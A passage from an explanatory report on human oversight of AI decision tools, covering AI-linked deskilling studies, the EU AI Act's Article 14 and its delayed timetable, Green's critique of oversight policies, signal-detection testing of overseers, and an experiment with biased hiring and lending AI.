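|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation before choosing | Yes | No |
| Recommendation and explanation after a first choice | Yes | No |
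| Explanation without a recommendation | Yes | Yes |

Gajos and Mamykina suggest that people who saw only an explanation had to think about it to reach a decision. People who also saw a recommendation could follow it and ignore the explanation, even when they had already made their own choice.

This seems to conflict with the chess training, where students tried first, then saw the answer, and improved a good deal. Motivation may explain the difference. The chess students had joined a club to get better and practised for 12 weeks, while people judging a few meals had less reason to remember why an answer was right. The chess experiment also did not randomly assign any students to train without tips, so some of the improvement would have come from practice alone.

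Explanations without a recommendation also increased over-reliance among some people in one of the exercise experiments. A hospital might accept that over-reliance in a training course, where a mistake does no harm, but not on a ward.

### Losing a skill already learned

A stronger test of skill loss follows people who are already good at a task. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) did this with 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. In a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and the AI marks suspected growths on the live video. The researchers looked only at examinations done without AI, during the three months before the centres introduced it and the three months after.

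Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4 per cent of 795 patients. Afterwards, they found one in 22.4 per cent of the 648 patients they examined without it. The drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

Other changes could have caused the decline. The study didn't randomly assign doctors to use AI, and the patients examined without it afterwards may have differed from the earlier ones in ways that adjusting for age and sex didn't capture. The centres also became much busier, with 1,382 examinations in the second period, including those with AI, so tired or hurried doctors may have missed more. Even if AI was responsible, the study can't show whether the doctors had lost an ability or just paid less attention when the marks were missing. They might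 have recovered after a few weeks without AI.

Long experience with AI in games suggests the opposite. *Training With AI* used differences in when chess computers spread to different places, and found that the computers helped players improve by replacing scarce human training partners. They were an imperfect substitute because players who trained with them didn't learn to exploit the mistakes people make.

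The University at Albany's *AI Shapes Human Decision Making in Go* describes a study of nearly 750,000 moves in the board game. Players made better decisions when they used strategies suggested by AI. This doesn't prove that their judgement improved, because players can memorise an AI's moves without understanding them. But the study gives no sign that access to a much stronger AI made them worse.

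Chess players usually have to compete without AI, so they have a strong reason to learn from it. A doctor who expects to have AI for every examination has less reason to practise without it.

Which part of the job the AI takes over may also matter. A chess warning leaves the player to find the move, which is most of the skill. The marks on a colonoscopy video also leave the doctor to decide what each spot is, but they take over much of the searching, and spotting growths is the skill that seems to have declined. By the same reasoning, chess players who always get warnings could become worse at recognising critical moments, even as they get better at finding moves. Training software could check for this by sometimes omitting the warnings and recording which critical moments players still stop to think about.

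## Human oversight in the EU AI Act

Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, many of the AI systems that banks and employers use for decisions such as lending and hiring count as high-risk. The Act will require *human oversight* of these systems, meaning that a person must monitor them and be able to correct or stop them.

### What Article 14 requires

The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current official text of the main rule. The first two of its five paragraphs require the system to be designed, with suitable interface tools, so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. This oversight aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse.

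The third paragraph makes the amount of oversight depend on the system's risks, its autonomy and where it is used. It also divides the work between the *provider*, which develops the system, and the *deployer*, which uses it. The provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

The fourth paragraph lists what the system must enable overseers to do:

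- understand its abilities and limits well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong
- stay aware of automation bias, especially when the system supplies "information or recommendations" for a human decision
- interpret its output correctly
- decide in any situation not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or bring it to a safe halt with a stop button or something similar

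These duties apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which leaves providers some room to interpret them. A chart of trade-offs supplies information, so a provider can't avoid the clause on automation bias by leaving out the recommendation. But the clause requires only awareness, and people can know about automation bias in general without noticing it in their own decisions.

The fifth paragraph adds a rule for remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in a crowd by their face. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The two-person rule does not apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law.

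Article 26 requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The division of duties between providers and deployers can cause difficulty when a bank buys software that shows only "refuse". The bank can train its staff to question the answer, but it may be unable to change what the software shows.

### When the rules apply

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed it without changing its wording.

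| High-risk system | Article 14 applies |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products covered by the safety laws in Annex I | From 2 August 2028 |
| Already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change to its design |
| Already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 at the latest |

Shumaker's *Council Gives Final Green Light to the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's summary, lists recruitment and credit scoring among the Annex III uses. A bank that installs a credit-scoring system before December 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without meeting Article 14, as long as its design doesn't change significantly.

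The same regulation weakened a related duty. Providers and deployers must take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

The delay was partly because the technical standards were late. Article 14 mentions interface tools without describing them, so standards and guidelines will matter a good deal to designers. The amended Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight. AESIA, Spain's AI supervisory agency, already has a guideline on Article 14, but it refers to the June 2024 version of the Act and so predates the new timetable.

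### Green's criticism

In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, Green (2021) surveyed 41 laws, guidelines and other policy documents, including the AI Act as first proposed. Twenty of them restricted decisions made solely by machines, 14 emphasised human discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. Green argues that all three approaches rely on people to do something they usually can't do reliably.

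Police in London judged a live facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overrode algorithms' recommendations to release defendants, and often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Training helps only partly, since automation bias can persist even after people are explicitly told to check the machine.

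Green also sees a basic contradiction in the overseer's job. An agency adopts an algorithm because it predicts better than the staff, then asks the same staff to correct it. The example of the 100 scans showed that staff can do this, but only if they override the algorithm selectively.

The evidence is more mixed than Green's conclusion suggests. Green cites a study of child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, who overrode many of an algorithm's errors. An article in The Parliament Magazine gives a similar example from Britain. Some of the judges' decisions are also hard to classify as right or wrong. A judge who detains someone against an algorithm's advice may put more weight on public safety, which isn't a factual mistake. Treating people with the same score differently by race is much harder to defend.

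Green's second criticism is that a human overseer can make a bad system seem acceptable. Police in Detroit wrongly arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work", although by the chief's own account the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy the system.

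The EU's two-person rule would help with such a system but would not make it reliable. Suppose 96 of every 100 matches are false, and a reviewer confirms 20 per cent of the false matches and 90 per cent of the true ones. One reviewer would confirm about 19 false matches and 4 true ones. Two independent reviewers would both confirm about 4 false matches and 3 true ones, so more than half of the confirmed matches would still be wrong. If the same convincing picture misleads both reviewers, the second reviewer would help even less.

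Green would instead require agencies to show that an algorithm is suitable before they adopt it. They would test it in the laboratory with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use it, publish the evidence, and obtain approval from the public or an elected body. After adoption, they would keep monitoring overrides. Some uses would remain unacceptable however well people oversaw them.

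Green cautiously identifies cognitive forcing and support tools that make no specific recommendation as promising design directions. But removing the recommendation may not be enough to protect people's priorities. Green describes experiments in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give risk more weight relative to other considerations. A chart that quantifies some objectives and omits others could have a similar effect.

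### Testing the overseers

Article 14 calls for effective oversight but sets no standard for judging whether it is effective. A regulator could merely check that an override button exists, or require an experiment in which overseers look for a known number of faulty outputs. Walter (2023) argues that organisations should rely on human overseers only where there is proof that they prevent harm in that particular use. The Parliament Magazine's article calls for mandatory tests and describes an experiment in which people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked.

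Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, suggest using signal detection theory to score such tests. Sensitivity is how well an overseer tells faulty (inaccurate or unfair) outputs from sound ones. Response bias is how readily they call an output faulty, which depends on how much evidence they require.

Suppose an AI makes 1,000 yes-or-no loan recommendations, of which 100 are faulty.

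| Overseer | Faulty outputs flagged, of 100 | Sound outputs flagged, of 900 | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusting | 50 | 144 | 1 |
| Suspicious | 84 | 450 | 1 |
| Skilled | 84 | 144 | 2 |

The trusting and suspicious overseers are equally good at recognising faults. The suspicious one catches 34 more faulty outputs but also flags 306 more sound ones, which is worthwhile only if missing a fault is more than nine times as bad as flagging a sound output. A bank can move an overseer's threshold by telling staff to be more or less cautious, but it would have to provide better training, information or tools to make either overseer as good at recognising faults as the skilled one.

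The bank also has to decide what happens after a flag. If every flag reversed the recommendation, even the skilled overseer would correct 84 errors and introduce 144 new ones. With the threshold that produces the most correct outputs, the skilled overseer could raise the total from 900 to about 930, but an overseer with a d′ of 1 could raise it only to about 901. If the bank instead sent flagged applications to a colleague for a full assessment, it could avoid many of the harmful reversals, but this would take more staff time.

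Unfairness is harder to test for than inaccuracy. A refusal may look reasonable until someone compares it with the bank's treatment of similar applicants, so even a skilled overseer who sees one application at a time can miss discrimination. The method also works only where people agree on which outputs are faulty, so it can't be used to decide whether a bank should put profit ahead of keeping borrowers out of debt.

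### Recruiters and bankers with a biased AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would correct an AI that discriminated. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues presented the work in a conference paper, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, and then in a longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025).

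The researchers first recruited 528 people in Germany and Italy to act as applicants. Each spent five minutes adding up sets of numbers, as a stand-in for work. Each also received a loan of 100 units, which grew to 300, and decided how much to pay back. The researchers used the results to train two kinds of AI: a "generic" one that used gender and nationality, and a "fair" one that used neither. The generic AI strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans.

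Then 1,411 human resources and banking professionals each chose between two applicants 12 times. 460 had no AI, 474 had the fair AI and 477 had the generic AI. With either AI, the screen showed a grade for each applicant overall and on each characteristic the AI used. The researchers told participants which AI they had and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. Participants earned more if the applicants they chose performed well.

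| | No AI | Fair AI | Generic AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Lending: average units repaid** | | | |
| Applicants people chose | 109.1 | 107.2 | 109.8 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | n/a | 114.9 | 119.8 |
| **Hiring: average sums completed** | | | |
| Applicants people chose | 59.1 | 59.9 | 59.9 |
| Applicants the AI recommended | n/a | 61.2 | 64.8 |

Participants followed even the strongest recommendations only about 55 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. They followed the fair AI no more often than the generic one, and neither improved their choices. The table may exaggerate what they lost by ignoring the advice, because the researchers trained the AI on these same applicants and had no separate group to test it on.

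Without AI, participants tended to favour women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias. The generic AI shifted choices towards men and against Italians. The two publications differ on how far choices shifted towards men. The paper reports that a bias against men became a bias against women, while the report's detailed results describe a smaller bias against men overall and a reversal among male participants.

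Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that the main problem was aversion to algorithms, not automation bias. But the generic AI changed who was chosen, so people can reject nearly half of a system's strongest recommendations and still adopt some of its discriminatory bias.

The results also raise doubts about relying on overseers' awareness. Participants rated the two AIs as equally fair, although the researchers had told them about the difference. Those who said they had relied on the AI were no more likely to have followed it. A bank therefore can't check for automation bias just by asking its staff.

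However, the experiment did not quite test oversight, because participants were asked to choose applicants who would perform well, and nobody instructed or paid them to prevent discrimination. Everyone with the generic AI received the warning, so the experiment can't show whether it helped. Nor can it show whether a short list or a chart of trade-offs would have led to less discrimination than recommendations, since all the participants with AI saw recommendations.

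The 13 professionals whom the researchers interviewed generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness. They also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the combined results of people and AI for bias, which could reveal patterns that nobody would notice in a single application.

### Three screens for the same loan

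The clauses of Article 14 affect the designs differently. Suppose someone asks a bank for €10,000 to replace a car they need for work. The bank's software estimates the following for three possible loans.

| Loan | Chance of default | Bank's expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| €4,000 | 5% | €340 |
| €7,000 | 9% | €390 |
| €10,000 | 15% | €120 |

The bank's software could show the loan officer only the most profitable choice, "Lend €7,000". It could instead show an unranked shortlist of €4,000 and €7,000, or show the whole table and let the officer choose. Article 14 requires that the officer can override the system, but it does not require software that lets the officer explore trade-offs, so any of the three designs could comply. The next table shows how each design is likely to affect the overseer's duties, based on the Act's wording and experiments on similar designs.

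| Duty | One recommendation | Short list | Visible trade-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice faults | Harder, because the estimates are hidden | Harder, for the same reason | Easier if a figure looks odd, but there is more to check |
| Guard against automation bias | Hardest | Hard if the list looks complete | Easier for the choice, but not for the estimates |
| Interpret the output | Easy to read, but the priorities are hidden | Unclear why €10,000 is missing | Possible, but takes time and some understanding of probability |
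| Override | Easy to do and to record | Requires a way to leave the list | Requires a way to choose a loan not shown |
| Stop the system | No difference | No difference | No difference |

The short list creates the clearest legal difficulty. In Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez's experiment, people were more accurate when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose an option outside it. But the overseer of a high-risk system must be able to disregard its output in any situation, so a bank would probably have to let officers choose outside the list, even if this lowered accuracy. It could ask officers to give a reason when they do so, which might discourage careless choices without preventing justified ones.

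Visible trade-offs would help an officer notice some faults but not others. If the table gave €10,000 a lower chance of default than €7,000, the officer might suspect a mistake. But if the software had misread the applicant's income, all three estimates could be wrong and still look consistent, and the officer would have to check the application to find out.

A single recommendation makes officers' decisions easier to monitor, because the bank can count how often they override it and check whether they do so more often for women or foreigners. When officers choose from a table, the bank has to compare their choices across similar applicants, which takes more data and more careful analysis.

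Leaving the choice to each officer can also lead to unequal treatment. One officer might lend €10,000 because the applicant needs the car, while another offers €4,000 to an identical applicant to avoid the risk of default. Green describes this as a tension between applying the same rules to everyone and responding to individual circumstances. When the law fixes who is entitled to a benefit, a caseworker should not weigh a claimant's entitlement against the agency's budget, so a recommendation with the relevant facts would suit that decision better.

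A bank's managers could explore the trade-offs in lending once, set a policy and give loan officers recommendations based on it, much as hospitals have done with radiotherapy plans. Officers would still need discretion for unusual applicants. HIIG, a Berlin research institute, concludes from a case study of lending that human judgement is indispensable in ambiguous cases. Yet the loan specialists in Dreyfuss and Hoong's experiment did worse than the AI alone, although they could not interview the applicants. A bank could test whether interviews help by recording what its officers learn from them and whether their overrides turn out well.

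The bank must also make sure officers can use the authority the Act gives them. If it sets strict profit targets, an officer who sees all three loans may still feel obliged to offer €7,000. The managers would then have made the choice, but the officer could get the blame if the borrower defaulted.
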